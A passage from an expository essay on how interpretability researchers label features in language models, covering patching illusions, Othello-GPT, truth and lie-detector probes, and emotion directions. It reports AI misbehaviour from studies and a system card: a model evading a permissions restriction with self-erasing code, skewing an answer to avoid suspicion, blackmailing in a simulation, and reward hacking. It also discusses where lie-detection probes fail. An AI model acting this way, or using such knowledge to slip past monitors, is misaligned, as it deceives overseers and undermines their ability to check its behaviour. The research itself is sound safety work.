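### When patching a direction is misleading

Researchers often patch an activation along only one direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that this can make that direction appear to carry a feature when it doesn't.

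As a simplified example, suppose a network contains three numbers, *a*, *b* and *c*, and its later layers respond only to the sum of *b* and *c*. The network's actual signal for a retraction in a text is *c*. The number *a* also indicates whether the text contains a retraction, but later layers ignore it. The number *b* could affect the output, but it is always zero.

| Text | *a* | *b* | *c* | Output |
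|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retraction | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Retraction | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| No retraction, after the patch | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The researcher patches the direction that mixes *a* and *b* equally. This changes their sum from −1 to 1, the sum in the other text, but keeps *a* − *b* at −1, so *a* becomes 0 and *b* becomes 1. The output is now 1, as if the text contained a retraction. The researcher may conclude that the network represents retractions along this direction, even though the network ignores *a*, which carries the information, and doesn't normally use *b*, which changed the output. Makelov and colleagues call a component like *b* a "dormant parallel pathway".

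In this example, patching *a* and *b* separately exposes the problem, because neither change affects the output. The danger is greatest when researchers search for the direction with the largest effect, because that search can find such mixtures. Makelov and colleagues don't conclude that patching directions is useless, and they discuss what further evidence it needs.

In a 2024 reply, Zhengxuan Wu, Geiger and others argued that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions by this definition, and that the illusions found in practice resulted from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. If they are right, failing such a check is a reason to suspect a label but doesn't refute it.

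### Othello-GPT: black or white, mine or yours

Othello-GPT allows a clearer comparison between rival accounts of what a feature represents than most networks do. Othello is a two-player game on an eight-by-eight board. The players take turns placing discs, one playing black and the other white. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour.

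In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves from 20 million random but legal games of Othello. Each token was the name of a square, such as A4. The model was given no board or rules and was trained only to predict the next move. Its top prediction was illegal in only 0.01% of cases, compared with 93% before training. Memorisation can't explain this, because a second model had an error rate of only 0.02% on test games, even though games starting with one of the four possible opening moves were left out of its training data.

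Li and colleagues then trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes did poorly and non-linear ones did well, so the team concluded that the model represented the board non-linearly. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, instead asked whether a disc belonged to the current player ("mine") or the opponent ("yours").

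| Type of probe | Categories | Accuracy at the best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Non-linear | Black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

The figure of 75% is about what a probe would score if it identified every empty square and guessed the colour of the others at random. According to Li and colleagues, about 53% of squares are empty, so such a probe would be right about 76% of the time.

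Ownership and turn together determine a disc's colour, since "my" discs are black on Black's turns and white on White's. But a linear probe can't compute colour from the two. To detect black discs, it would have to give high scores to "mine on Black's turn" and "yours on White's turn", and low scores to "mine on White's turn" and "yours on Black's turn". A linear score is a sum of one part for ownership and one for turn, so the two high scores would have to add up to the same total as the two low ones, which is impossible.

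The activations therefore carry information about both colour and ownership, and both meet Harding's information condition. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) argues that ownership is the more natural content because the rules for legal moves depend only on which discs are one's own and which are the opponent's. That makes it plausible that the model uses ownership, but a model that tracked colour and whose turn it was could also play legally.

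Interventions can test this. Li and colleagues changed the activations in small steps until their non-linear probe classified one disc as the opposite colour. They repeated this at several layers, because later layers would otherwise have taken in information about the original board. Nanda and colleagues instead added the "mine" or "yours" direction for the disc's square at every layer. Over 1,000 positions, they counted the mismatches between the moves to which the model now gave the highest probability and the legal moves on the altered board. The average was 2.72 mistakes without any intervention, 0.12 with the non-linear method, and 0.10 with the added direction.

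This shows that later layers use the representation of the board, but altering one disc doesn't establish whether they use its colour or its owner, because on Black's turn a white disc that becomes "mine" also becomes black. Testing on both players' turns can separate the two. Adding the "mine" direction should make a disc black on Black's turns and white on White's. If later layers treated the direction as "black", adding it would produce the wrong board on White's turns. The low error rate therefore supports "mine", provided that the 1,000 positions include turns by both players.

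Nanda and colleagues found further support in the model's attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. Some heads take information only from the current player's moves and others only from the opponent's, and they switch between odd and even moves as the turn changes.

There is also a minimal alternative to any label about the board. The model receives only a list of moves, so "this disc is mine" might just mean that the list has a certain pattern. Li and colleagues tested some altered boards that no legal game could reach, and the model still predicted moves that would be legal on them. No legal list of moves corresponds to such a board, so a label about patterns in legal lists doesn't predict this, whereas a label about the board does. (The board is only a position under the rules, since nobody placed any discs in the random games.)

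The model's internal board doesn't explain everything the model does. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the correct moves sometimes appear at an earlier layer than the complete board, and that this becomes more common towards the end. They suggest that simpler rules may be enough when few squares are empty. But changing the internal board still changed the predicted moves in late positions, with only 0.11 mistakes on average. The model seems to use both the board and simpler rules, so the label "mine" can be correct even though some predictions don't depend on it.

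Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello and found that all of them learned the layout of the board, with very similar features. This makes it less likely that the original result was peculiar to one network. The interventions are better evidence for choosing between colour and ownership, which this finding doesn't directly address.

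### Labels taken from effects

Researchers can also label a feature based on its effects. Liu and Deng describe an output-centred method by Gur-Arieh and colleagues that multiplies an SAE unit's direction by the weights the model uses to compute each token's logit. The tokens with the highest results are those the unit promotes most directly, and a language model can use this list to write the label.

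Liu and Deng's own account describes a unit from the weights, without example texts. They compute both the tokens that activate the unit and the tokens it promotes. One unit in Gemma-2-9B promotes "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "chilled", and another promotes words for "your" in several languages. They count a unit as semantic if its top ten tokens have similar spellings and embeddings, and its effect is concentrated on a few tokens.

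By this standard, an average of 24% of units in Gemma-2-2B and 26% in Gemma-2-9B are semantic. In Llama-3.1-8B, the share rises from almost zero in the first layers to more than half in the last. The percentages depend on cut-offs that Liu and Deng set at the median for one layer, so they don't measure how many units really have a meaning. The changes from layer to layer are more reliable, because they remained similar when Liu and Deng moved the cut-offs.

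They also checked the predicted effects by ablation. In 88% to 100% of pairs, setting a semantic unit to zero changed the logit of its top token more than ablating a comparable non-semantic unit did. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1 for semantic units, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the others. This confirms that later layers don't usually cancel the effect. But some effect was expected from the arithmetic, as with the "wait" unit, so the result isn't evidence that the units represent anything beyond the words they promote.

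Other units mainly affect where the next layer gets its information. An attention head selects which earlier tokens to draw on by comparing a "query" from the current token with a "key" from each earlier one. Liu and Deng found units that strongly influence one or the other. At the median, ablating units that shape queries changed the head's behaviour at least 43 times as much as ablating comparable units, and ablating units that shape keys changed it 9 to 37 times as much. Such a unit may be important without promoting any recognisable word, so a list of output tokens would give us no useful label for it.

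### Representations a model could put into words

Multiplying a direction by the output numbers ignores what the layers in between do. Gurnee and colleagues tried to take this into account in 2026 with a method called the J-lens, which Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, explain. It measures how a small change at layer ℓ affects the final layer, at the same token and later ones, on average over many texts:

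$$
J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],\qquad t'\ge t
$$

Multiplying an activation by *J* gives its expected effect on the final layer. The model's output step then turns that effect into a ranking of tokens. Gurnee and colleagues interpret the top tokens as those the model is poised to say, even if it never writes them. *J* is an average and may be wrong for a particular text, because the effect of changing one activation depends on the others.

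The ranking also contains only single tokens. When a model has to get from a description of a black hole to "event horizon", the J-lens may show "black", which would fit black coffee equally well. Gong and colleagues therefore ask the model to complete promising tokens into phrases. They put each phrase into a standard text, record the activations it produces, and compare these with the original activation. On 2,400 questions with an unstated intermediate concept, their method ranked that concept in the top ten for an average of 36.6% of questions across five models with the J-lens, and 54.5% with a related lens. When they replaced the representation of one concept with that of another, the models' answers shifted towards those that fit the new concept, which is evidence that the models use the information in these representations.

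In an example that bears on our process label, Gong and colleagues gave a model two similar puzzles, one of which contained a contradiction. The model answered "Noor is the youngest" both times, but their method produced the phrase "contradiction between the statements" only for the contradictory puzzle. They conclude that the model had detected the contradiction. That may be right, but the identical answers provide no evidence that later layers used this information. The method also chooses only among phrases that the model proposes after reading the puzzle. If the model doesn't propose a minimal label, such as one about two particular words that occur together, the method can't choose it over the deeper phrase.

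### Whether output labels are deep

A label based on output words can be just as minimal as one based on input words. "Promotes the word 'wait'" describes an effect close to the feature in the causal chain. Saying that the feature makes the model reconsider is a deeper claim, and the promoted word is only a sign of that reconsidering.

A feature's effect also isn't necessarily what it represents. The frog's signal makes its tongue shoot out, but no theory of the frog implies that the signal represents the tongue. On a consumer theory, a unit that promotes "wait" could represent "the last result is wrong". A label based on its output would then correctly describe what the unit does but not what it represents. An exception might be a unit that works like a desire in Papineau's theory and so represents its own effect.

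A label based on a unit's outputs is deeper when the words the unit promotes share only their meaning. The unit that promotes "your" in several languages is a modest example, much like a unit that responds to translations of the same text. Liu and Deng's criteria may miss the best cases because they require the top tokens to be spelled similarly. A unit that promoted "wait", "however" and "let me check" might not meet them, although it would be a better candidate for the label "reconsidering" than one that promoted only "wait", "Wait" and "waiting".

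The most useful evidence comes from comparing what activates a unit with what the unit promotes. If a unit responds to "wait" and promotes "wait", it may only help the model repeat the word. If it responds to many kinds of arithmetic mistake and promotes many ways of introducing a correction, neither list of words explains the other, but the label "the last result is wrong" would explain both why the unit is active and why its effects are useful. Patching could test this label further by copying the unit's activity after a wrong step into the model's run on a solution in which every step is right.

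## Labels for truth, deception and emotion

Wrongly labeling a feature "true", "lying" or "desperate" matters more than mistaking a curve detector for a wheel detector, because developers may rely on such labels to judge whether a model is safe. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which reports on the model's abilities and risks, has a section on monitoring internal activations at large scale. What developers can learn from such monitoring depends on how deep a label the evidence supports.

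### Truth and belief

When a model gives a false answer, it may have learned something false, or it may have the right answer in its activations and output a different one. To tell these cases apart, researchers have looked for features that represent whether a statement is true. Williams and colleagues describe two early attempts, both from 2023. In one, Azaria and Mitchell trained a classifier on the activations a model computed for true and false sentences about topics such as cities and animals. It classified 71% to 83% of sentences correctly, depending on the model. They described this as extracting the model's belief, and called their paper "The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying".

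Burns and colleagues did without truth labels. They turned each question into two opposite statements, *x*⁺ and *x*⁻, and trained a probe *p* to minimise

$$
\big[p(x^+)-(1-p(x^-))\big]^2+\min\{p(x^+),\,p(x^-)\}^2
$$

The first term is zero if the two probabilities add up to one, and the second is zero if one of them is zero. A probe that always gives 0.5 has a loss of 0.25. A probe that gives 1 to every true statement and 0 to every false one has a loss of zero, but so does any probe that gives 1 to one statement in each pair and 0 to the other for some other reason. For example, a probe could track whether most people would accept a statement, which picks out one statement from nearly every pair, and usually the true one.

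The philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann tested both methods and found that the probes did not generalise well. For example, classifiers trained on affirmative statements did badly on negated ones, such as "Kraków is not in Brazil". They also argued that a state is a belief only if the system uses it.

Marks and Tegmark responded in 2024 with interventions and new datasets. The datasets included negated statements, which help separate truth from a more minimal description, the probability of the words. "Kraków is not in Poland" is false although its last word is easy to predict, and "Kraków is not in Brazil" is true although its last word is surprising. They also added the direction they had found to the activations for false statements, which made the model more likely to classify the statements as true. These results are evidence that later layers use the direction and that it represents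 more than how predictable the words are. They don't rule out that it represents "most people would accept this", since people accept nearly all simple truths about cities.

Calling such a feature a belief adds a further claim, that the model itself takes the statement to be true. Herrmann and Levinstein later proposed four criteria for this:

- **Accuracy:** The feature is usually right about matters on which we would expect the model to be well informed.
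- **Coherence:** Its values fit together logically. If it is high for a statement, it should be low for the negation.
- **Uniformity:** The same way of reading the feature works for different subjects and kinds of sentence.
- **Use:** The model relies on the feature to produce its output.

Williams and colleagues treat these criteria as matters of degree, so a feature can be more or less like a belief. The accuracy criterion has to allow for some mistakes. If a model has learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a feature for its beliefs should be active on that false statement, whereas a feature for truth would be in error if it were active. A researcher who trains a probe on the correct answers will count this activity as a failure of the probe, whether the feature is labelled as belief or truth.

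Current probes do poorly on uniformity. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) took eight probes from earlier research and tested them on models playing characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist. The test used 8,916 responses from three models, reviewed by people. Many of the probes failed to identify the falsehoods, particularly when the correct and incorrect answers both came from the same character. This is the fairest comparison, because if every false answer came from the conspiracy theorist and every true answer from an ordinary assistant, a probe could separate them by detecting the character.

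Von Klinski and colleagues conclude that current lie detection probes are "far from reliable" and recommend training data in which truth doesn't correlate with such other properties. The models may still have a feature for truth, since the probes may have found the wrong directions. Role-play also suggests that a feature might represent "true according to whoever is speaking". This would be useful to a model that learned to predict many people's writing, because what a conspiracy theorist writes next depends on what the conspiracy theorist believes. On a consumer theory, the feature could then be correct when it is active on a falsehood that the speaker believes.

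### What a deception feature could represent

A deception label can mean at least three things. The feature might respond to text about deceiving, to false statements, or to an intention to make someone believe something false. Only the third is deception in the usual philosophical sense, which Williams and colleagues give as intentionally causing another agent to form a false belief. Simple cases separate the three:

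| Case | Text about deceiving | False statement | Intention to cause a false belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| An accurate summary of a novel about a swindler | active | silent | silent |
| An honest mistake about a date | silent | active | silent |
| A true but selective answer, meant to mislead | silent | silent | active |

Lying overlaps with the last two. To lie is to assert something you don't believe, usually to mislead. By this definition, a false statement in a joke, a story or a role-play isn't a lie, because the speaker isn't asserting it. People disagree about whether language models have beliefs and intentions, or can assert anything. One response is to weaken the definition and call an output deceptive if it predictably misleads people. Williams and colleagues point out that this removes much of the reason to look inside the model, since behaviour alone would then show whether an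 output is deceptive.

Many tests, such as the 2025 collection of honest and dishonest replies Liars' Bench, use lies that a model tells on instruction, where all three contents usually occur together. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) explains that a reply in Liars' Bench counts as a lie if the model was instructed to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise gets right. The second condition excludes honest mistakes, but the instructions are text about deceiving, so a probe that responded only to them could still get a good score. The same paper also tests probes on types of lie that were not in their training data, to check whether they learn more than one type.

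*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, is the most thorough attempt to separate instructed lies from others. It defines a lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false, whether or not the model intends to deceive. The model must also know at the time that it is lying, because a detector would have nothing to find if the model held the belief only in other contexts.

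In their first set of tests, Cooney and colleagues used general-knowledge questions that a model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. They paired each question with one of 64 prompts that encouraged honesty and one of 64 that led the model to lie. They acknowledge that some of the lying prompts, such as those involving role-play, might make a model sincerely adopt the false belief.

For the second set, they trained models to lie without any prompt. This is difficult because a model trained to say the sky is green may have come to believe it, or may produce the sentence as a reflex, and it isn't lying in either case. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of existing models trained this way and found little evidence that the models held the beliefs they supposedly lied about. If the models lacked those beliefs, earlier results with them are hard to interpret, whether the detectors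 succeeded or failed.

The researchers trained 13 new models that wrote out their reasoning before answering. One kind treated the user as a woman but denied having any information about the user's gender. The researchers kept only replies whose reasoning showed the hidden belief. They also tested whether the belief affected other tasks. When a user asked for a French translation of "I went to the bakery", the model used the feminine form "allée". Across a range of such tasks, the gender models relied on the hidden belief in 60% of cases when built on one underlying model and 78% when built on the other. The tasks did not strictly require the belief, so even a model that held it firmly would not have reached 100%.

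The researchers then compared three detectors that read the model's activations or its probabilities for particular words:

- **Apollo probe:** This design by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reads the activations during the model's answer. Its training data pairs prompts for honesty or deception with factual statements.
- **Did-You-Lie probe:** The researchers ask the model whether it lied in its last message and read the activations when it answers yes or no. In the training data, some lying models confess and others deny it, so the word "no" doesn't distinguish a lie from an honest reply.
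- **Unrelated questions:** The researchers ask 50 yes-or-no questions that have nothing to do with the lie. A classifier looks for a pattern in the probabilities of the answers.

The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest replies it passes. A balanced accuracy of 0.50 is chance. The table also gives the AUROC, the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen lie higher than a randomly chosen honest reply. All the figures are medians.

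| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

At its usual threshold, the Apollo probe was hardly better than chance at detecting trained lies, but its scores still ranked lies above honest replies fairly often. Some of its failure is therefore due to the threshold, which the researchers had set using ordinary texts. A different threshold might catch more lies, but an auditor can't easily find it without already knowing which replies are lies.

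The drop could be due to the training or to the kind of lie. To find out, Cooney and colleagues gave ordinary models the instructions about gender as a prompt. The Apollo probe and the unrelated questions again did poorly, which suggests that they fail on this kind of lie whether it is trained or prompted. The Did-You-Lie probe kept a balanced accuracy of 0.85, so its drop seems to come from the training. "Lying" is therefore too deep a label for the first two detectors. It fits the third somewhat better, but not well enough for an auditor to trust that probe on a newly trained model.

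Detection of prompted lies improved as models became more capable, across 31 models with between 2 billion and a trillion weights. Another detector, a language model that reads the subject model's written reasoning, scored 0.82 on the trained lies. But the researchers had selected those lies because the reasoning revealed the model's belief, which gave this detector an advantage. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had earlier reported that their probe caught at least 96% of lies with 1% false alarms. Cooney and colleagues also found an error in how the published code for that probe set the threshold, and correcting it lowered the share to 73.2%.

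Evidence about SAE features for deception is more anecdotal. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) discusses two episodes from the Mythos Preview system card. In one, the model got around a permissions restriction with code that then erased itself. In the other, it deliberately widened a confidence interval (the range it gave for an uncertain quantity) to avoid looking suspicious. Features labelled "concealment", "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion" were active.

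These labels cover more than false statements, since self-erasing code can mislead someone without stating anything. But the features could plausibly represent text about deception instead. Code that removes its own traces probably resembles descriptions of break-ins, and a feature for that subject could be active whether or not the model intended to hide anything. One test would be to give the model the same record but present it as someone else's work. If the features were equally active, they would not specifically represent the model's own intention, although they could still represent concealment by whoever did the work. Peiris's summary of the system card includes steering experiments on features for transgressive actions, but none on the concealment features.

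Even a correct deception label may not be enough for developers to decide whether to remove a circuit. Williams and colleagues imagine three circuits that all withhold information. One hides dangerous abilities from regulators, another protects people's home addresses, and the third refuses to diagnose chest pain and sends the user to emergency care. A method that detects only the withholding would give all three the same label, but developers should presumably remove the first and keep the others.

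### Representing fear and being afraid

In 2026, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic reported that they had found directions for 171 emotion concepts in the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, repeated part of the study on Gemma 2 27B, using the version that had not been trained as an assistant. The method has three steps:

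1. A language model writes 12 short stories for each combination of an emotion and one of 100 topics, 205,200 in all. A story has to show a character's emotion without naming it.
2. The researchers run the stories through the model under study and average its activations from the 50th token onwards. For each emotion *e*, they take the average over its stories, *h̄*ₑ, and subtract the average over all 171 emotions.
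3. They remove the directions along which the activations vary most in emotionally neutral conversations, until they have removed those that account for half of this variation.

Before the third step, the direction for an emotion is therefore

$$
v_e=\bar h_e-\frac{1}{171}\sum_{e'}\bar h_{e'}
$$

The stories don't name the emotion, so the direction for fear can't have come from the word "afraid". Hollowell read 300 of the stories and found no exceptions. But frightened characters tremble, whisper and look over their shoulders, so the direction could still represent the vocabulary of frightening scenes.

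The directions are arranged similarly to how people classify emotions. In both models, the directions differ mainly in valence, or how pleasant the emotion is. Their positions on this axis correlated with human ratings at 0.81 in Claude and 0.72 in Gemma. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) reports correlations of up to 0.76 and 0.83 in two other models, and used stories by two language models to check that the result didn't depend on which model wrote them. For arousal, or how agitated the emotion is, the correlations were 0.66 in Claude and 0.67 in Gemma. The arousal result in Gemma held only with all 171 emotions and in late layers, so Hollowell doesn't count it as replicated.

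This resemblance is weak evidence for a deep label, because much of it is already present in Gemma's embeddings, before any layer has processed the text. The correlation with human ratings in the embeddings was 0.48 for valence and 0.18 for arousal. Pleasant and unpleasant emotions involve different words, so averaging over those words could produce much of the arrangement. The later layers add more for arousal than for valence.

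Looking at the tokens where a direction is most active can also mislead. At least 52% of Gemma's directions peaked on a token that doesn't express a concept by itself. Even when a text contained the name of the emotion, the peak fell on it only 6.1% of the time. This is evidence against labeling a direction as representing a single word, but the label "fear" could still be right. Hollowell mentions a 2023 study by Tigges and colleagues in which models gathered information about a passage's sentiment at punctuation marks and names. A peak at a comma may therefore reflect the text before it.

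Another minimal description of an emotion feature is that it represents the general tone of what the model is about to write. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026) extracts eight emotion directions from 7,417 labelled texts and tests whether activity along them adds any information about sentiment beyond what the model's output already gives. If it added none, the names of particular emotions would be unnecessary for that task.

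If the direction for fear does represent more than words and tone, it could represent fear as a subject, a particular character's fear, or a state of the model. Peiris reports that Sofroniew and colleagues found the same direction active whether a fictional character, the user or the model was in the frightening situation. They also found that its activity depends on whether fear is relevant at that point in the text and doesn't persist like a mood. These findings fit a general concept of fear that the model applies to anyone, including the assistant character whose lines it writes.

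That is close to what Sofroniew and colleagues claim. They say Claude has "functional emotions", meaning that its emotion concepts produce patterns of expression and behaviour modelled on those of people under the influence of an emotion. They don't claim that Claude feels anything. The evidence that these concepts influence behaviour comes from steering. In a simulated company, Claude resorted to blackmail in 22% of runs. The rate rose to 72% when the researchers strengthened the direction for "desperate" and weakened the one for "calm", and fell to zero when they did the opposite.

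Goldenberg and Gross (2026) object in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* that this shows only that the model has concepts of emotions. Someone reading a thriller can represent a character's fear without being afraid. Similarly, evidence that a feature represents fear doesn't establish that the feature is part of a fearful state.

The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross say that an emotion has two functions. It interprets a situation according to what matters to the individual, and it reorganises how the individual deals with it. Fear, for example, narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body to act. They find some evidence of the first function in Claude but none of the second. They add that brain studies have not found a consistent pattern of activity for each emotion, so a single direction for fear looks more like a concept than like human fear. That comparison is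 suggestive, but a system could have emotions that work differently from ours, and Goldenberg and Gross accept that an emotion need not be biological.

Their argument about reorganisation relies partly on a language model performing the same sequence of computations every time. This doesn't settle the matter, because within that sequence the model's attention heads draw on different tokens depending on the activations. Liu and Deng found SAE units that strongly influence which tokens the heads draw on. Researchers could test whether the direction for fear makes the heads concentrate on threats in the text, and for how long. A positive result would be some evidence for the second function.

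Peiris proposes another alternative interpretation, that the directions represent situations. People use emotional language to describe what is happening to someone, so a direction for desperation might really represent "an agent that is running out of options". Peiris's example is an episode in which the Mythos Preview model tried to prove something unprovable. The "desperate" direction became more active while the model was making genuine attempts and less active when it settled on a trick that made the problem trivial. It briefly became more active again when the model doubted the trick. Then the "hopeful" and "satisfied" directions became more active as the model presented an incorrect proof.

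Peiris argues that satisfaction with a wrong answer is odd if the directions represent functional emotions but expected if they represent having found a way forward. However, people feel relieved when they find a way out of a difficulty, even a dishonest one. Steering towards "desperate" increased reward hacking (passing a test by cheating) but left the text composed. Peiris thinks that real desperation should have been visible, but this argument has the same weakness, because people can hide desperation.

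A stronger argument is that emotions with the same valence have different effects. Desperation preceded reward hacking, but in other experiments negative emotions made the model stop and think before destructive actions, and positive ones made such actions more common. A direction for the personality trait "perfectionist" had the same restraining effect as one for "paranoia". Peiris can explain this if both directions put the model in a careful, risk-aware situation. A defender of functional emotions can answer that paranoia and desperation are different emotions and should have different effects. But as Peiris notes, the hypothesis becomes hard to refute if a different emotion can explain each new result. Explanations based on situations are also hard to refute unless we say in advance which situations the directions represent.

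The two hypotheses make different predictions about the concealment episodes, for which the system card reports SAE features but no emotion directions. Peiris expects the emotion directions to show little activity there if what matters about the situation lies outside them. In Gemma, each layer's activations have 4,608 dimensions. The 171 emotion directions span at most 170 of these because they sum to zero, so a monitor that reads only those directions can't detect changes in the remaining dimensions, of which there are at least 4,438. Peiris suggests that Anthropic could find out whether anything relevant to safety happens there by measuring the emotion directions in the same episodes.

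### Relying on silence and dismissing activity

The costs of a wrong label depend on whether developers act on a feature's activity or on its silence. A label that is too deep is most dangerous when the feature is silent. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden goal and believes that it has it. The auditor asks the model, which denies it, and a probe labelled "lying" remains silent. If π is the initial probability, *R* is the share of lies the probe catches and *f* is its rate of false alarms, the probability of such a goal is now

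$$
\frac{\pi(1-R)}{\pi(1-R)+(1-\pi)(1-f)}
$$

The auditor might use the Apollo probe's balanced accuracy of 0.85 on prompted lies. At a 1% false alarm rate, the probe would then catch 71% of lies, so a negative result lowers the probability to 3.2%. But if the goal came from training, the balanced accuracy of 0.52 is more relevant. At the same false alarm rate, the probe catches only 5% of such lies, and a negative result leaves the probability at 9.6%. Cooney and colleagues give an example of what a safety argument might rely on, which is a probability of at least 95% that a model does not believe it has a particular goal. If the goal came from training, an auditor who used the 0.85 figure would wrongly conclude that the model met this standard.

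Cooney and colleagues use "strong hope" for the idea that detectors could support such claims, and they consider it far out of reach. Their "weak hope" is that detectors can be one auditing tool among many. A probe can be useful for that purpose even if it detects only something correlated with lying, such as general misbehaviour, because an alarm leads to further investigation. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) presents a method for detecting knowledge that a model doesn't reveal, and similarly recommends combining the method with other checks.

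*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) reports the psychologist Justin Barrett's view that people evolved to see agents too readily because mistaking a bush for a predator is less dangerous than the reverse. The same reasoning supports accepting false alarms in monitoring when they are easy to investigate. It doesn't support using a deep label such as "deception" when the feature is inactive, because the label then leads people to overlook any deception that is present.

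A minimal label can cause the opposite mistake. A developer might decide that the "desperate" direction represents only scenes in which people run out of options. When it rises while a model is working on a task, the developer ignores it because the model has no emotions. The developer may be right about both the label and emotions, but the rise could still lead to harm. In the experiment with Claude, changing this direction and the one for "calm" moved the rate of blackmail between zero and 72%. Similarly, the frog's signal makes its tongue shoot out even if the signal represents only a small dark moving thing.

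The steering result doesn't show how dangerous a natural rise would be, because the researchers changed two directions at once, in a simulated scenario, and possibly by more than those directions normally vary. To find out, developers could check whether natural rises precede harmful actions, then ablate the direction in those cases and see whether the actions become less common. They wouldn't first need to decide whether the direction represents an emotion or a situation.

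## When the evidence leaves several labels standing

Suppose researchers have run every test on the invented "wait" unit. In worked solutions, the unit is equally active at the word "wait" whether the step before it was right or wrong. It makes later layers rely less on the last result, a response they learned while a program rewarded correct final answers. Two labels fit this evidence. "The word 'wait' in a worked solution" describes what activates the unit, and "the last result is wrong" describes the condition that made the later layers' response useful.

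Whether the unit's activity after a correct step counts as an error depends on the label. No further experiment on the unit will settle this, because people who prefer different labels already agree about when the unit is active and what it does. More often, two labels remain only because nobody has tried the texts that would distinguish between them, and the solution is to try those texts. When no such texts are left to try, there are at least four ways to respond.

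### Preferring the lower label

Psychologists who study animals have a rule, Morgan's canon, for choosing between modest and ambitious interpretations. Conwy Lloyd Morgan wrote in 1894 that we may not explain an action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one can explain it. He was criticising contemporaries who saw a dog open a latched gate with its nose and concluded that it understood the latch. The dog might only have learned by trial and error that pushing there opens the gate.

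According to Fitzpatrick's *Against Morgan's Canon*, defenders of the canon usually argue that people are naturally inclined to explain animal behaviour by human-like abilities, so researchers need a counterweight. Interpretability researchers have a similar reason for caution, since their usual scoring methods barely penalise a label that is too broad. A rule that favours minimal labels would counteract that leniency.

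Fitzpatrick thinks psychologists should abandon the canon, and he distinguishes several versions of it. When the evidence fits both a lower and a higher explanation, the "conservative" version requires us to accept the lower one, while the "restraining" version only forbids us to accept the higher one.

His main objection is to the conservative version. If the evidence fits both explanations equally well, accepting the lower one goes beyond the evidence, just as accepting the higher one would. Crediting an animal with too little is also an error, and the conservative canon makes that error more likely. A researcher who is worried about bias could remain neutral.

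The objection is even stronger for features, because a long enough list of input patterns will fit any finite record of activity. Some minimal label is always available, so a researcher who followed the conservative canon could never accept a deep one, whatever the tests showed. Fitzpatrick uses the term "armchair denialism" for the corresponding habit in psychology of concluding that an animal lacks a higher ability just because one can think of a lower explanation that would fit the data.

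Defenders of the canon often appeal to simplicity, which comes in several kinds that can conflict. Morgan himself thought it was often simpler to explain an animal's behaviour in the same way as a person's. If people and a closely related primate behave alike, one ability inherited from a common ancestor may be a simpler explanation than two that evolved separately. The same conflict arises when labelling a network's features. A list of forty phrases in three languages names only input patterns, but it is a more complicated label than "a correction".

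Another defence is that lower processes are more common in nature and therefore more likely in any given case. Fitzpatrick doubts that anyone knows how common the higher ones are. But he accepts that background information can favour a lower explanation in particular cases. For example, a fruit fly's brain is probably too small for the fly to represent its own mental states.

Liu and Deng found a strong link between units and particular tokens only in early layers, so the relevant background for a network could be the layer. This is a reason to expect word labels in the first layers, but not to prefer them everywhere.

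Clatterbuck and Sober (2025), in *Lloyd Morgan's Good Argument for his Canon*, defend Morgan's own argument for the canon, an argument philosophers have generally considered fatally flawed. Even if their defence is sound, it may not apply to our two labels. Understanding a latch and learning by trial and error are different processes, so we could find out which the dog used by giving it a new kind of latch. The two labels for the "wait" unit describe the same process, so choosing the higher one would not credit the network with any additional ability.

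### Accepting indeterminacy

If no fact makes one label correct and the others wrong, perhaps the unit has no single content. Bergman (2021), in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?*, defends this view for simple animal signals and calls it "indeterminacy realism". If he is right, a theory that leaves the frog's signal undecided between "fly" and "small dark moving thing" describes the signal correctly.

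Philosophers disagree both about which rule fixes the content of the frog's representation and about which answer a good rule should give. Neander would reject a rule that gave "food", and Millikan would reject one that gave "small, dark, moving thing". Bergman thinks the best explanation for this disagreement is that there is no determinate content for them to agree on.

He also describes a trade-off, which he takes from Martínez, that helps explain why both answers are attractive. In the invented record from the pond, the frog's signal came on for ten small dark things, eight of which were flies.

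| Content | How often the signal is correct | Average benefit when it is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Small dark moving thing | 10 times out of 10 | 3.8 units of fitness |
| Fly | 8 times out of 10 | 5 units of fitness |

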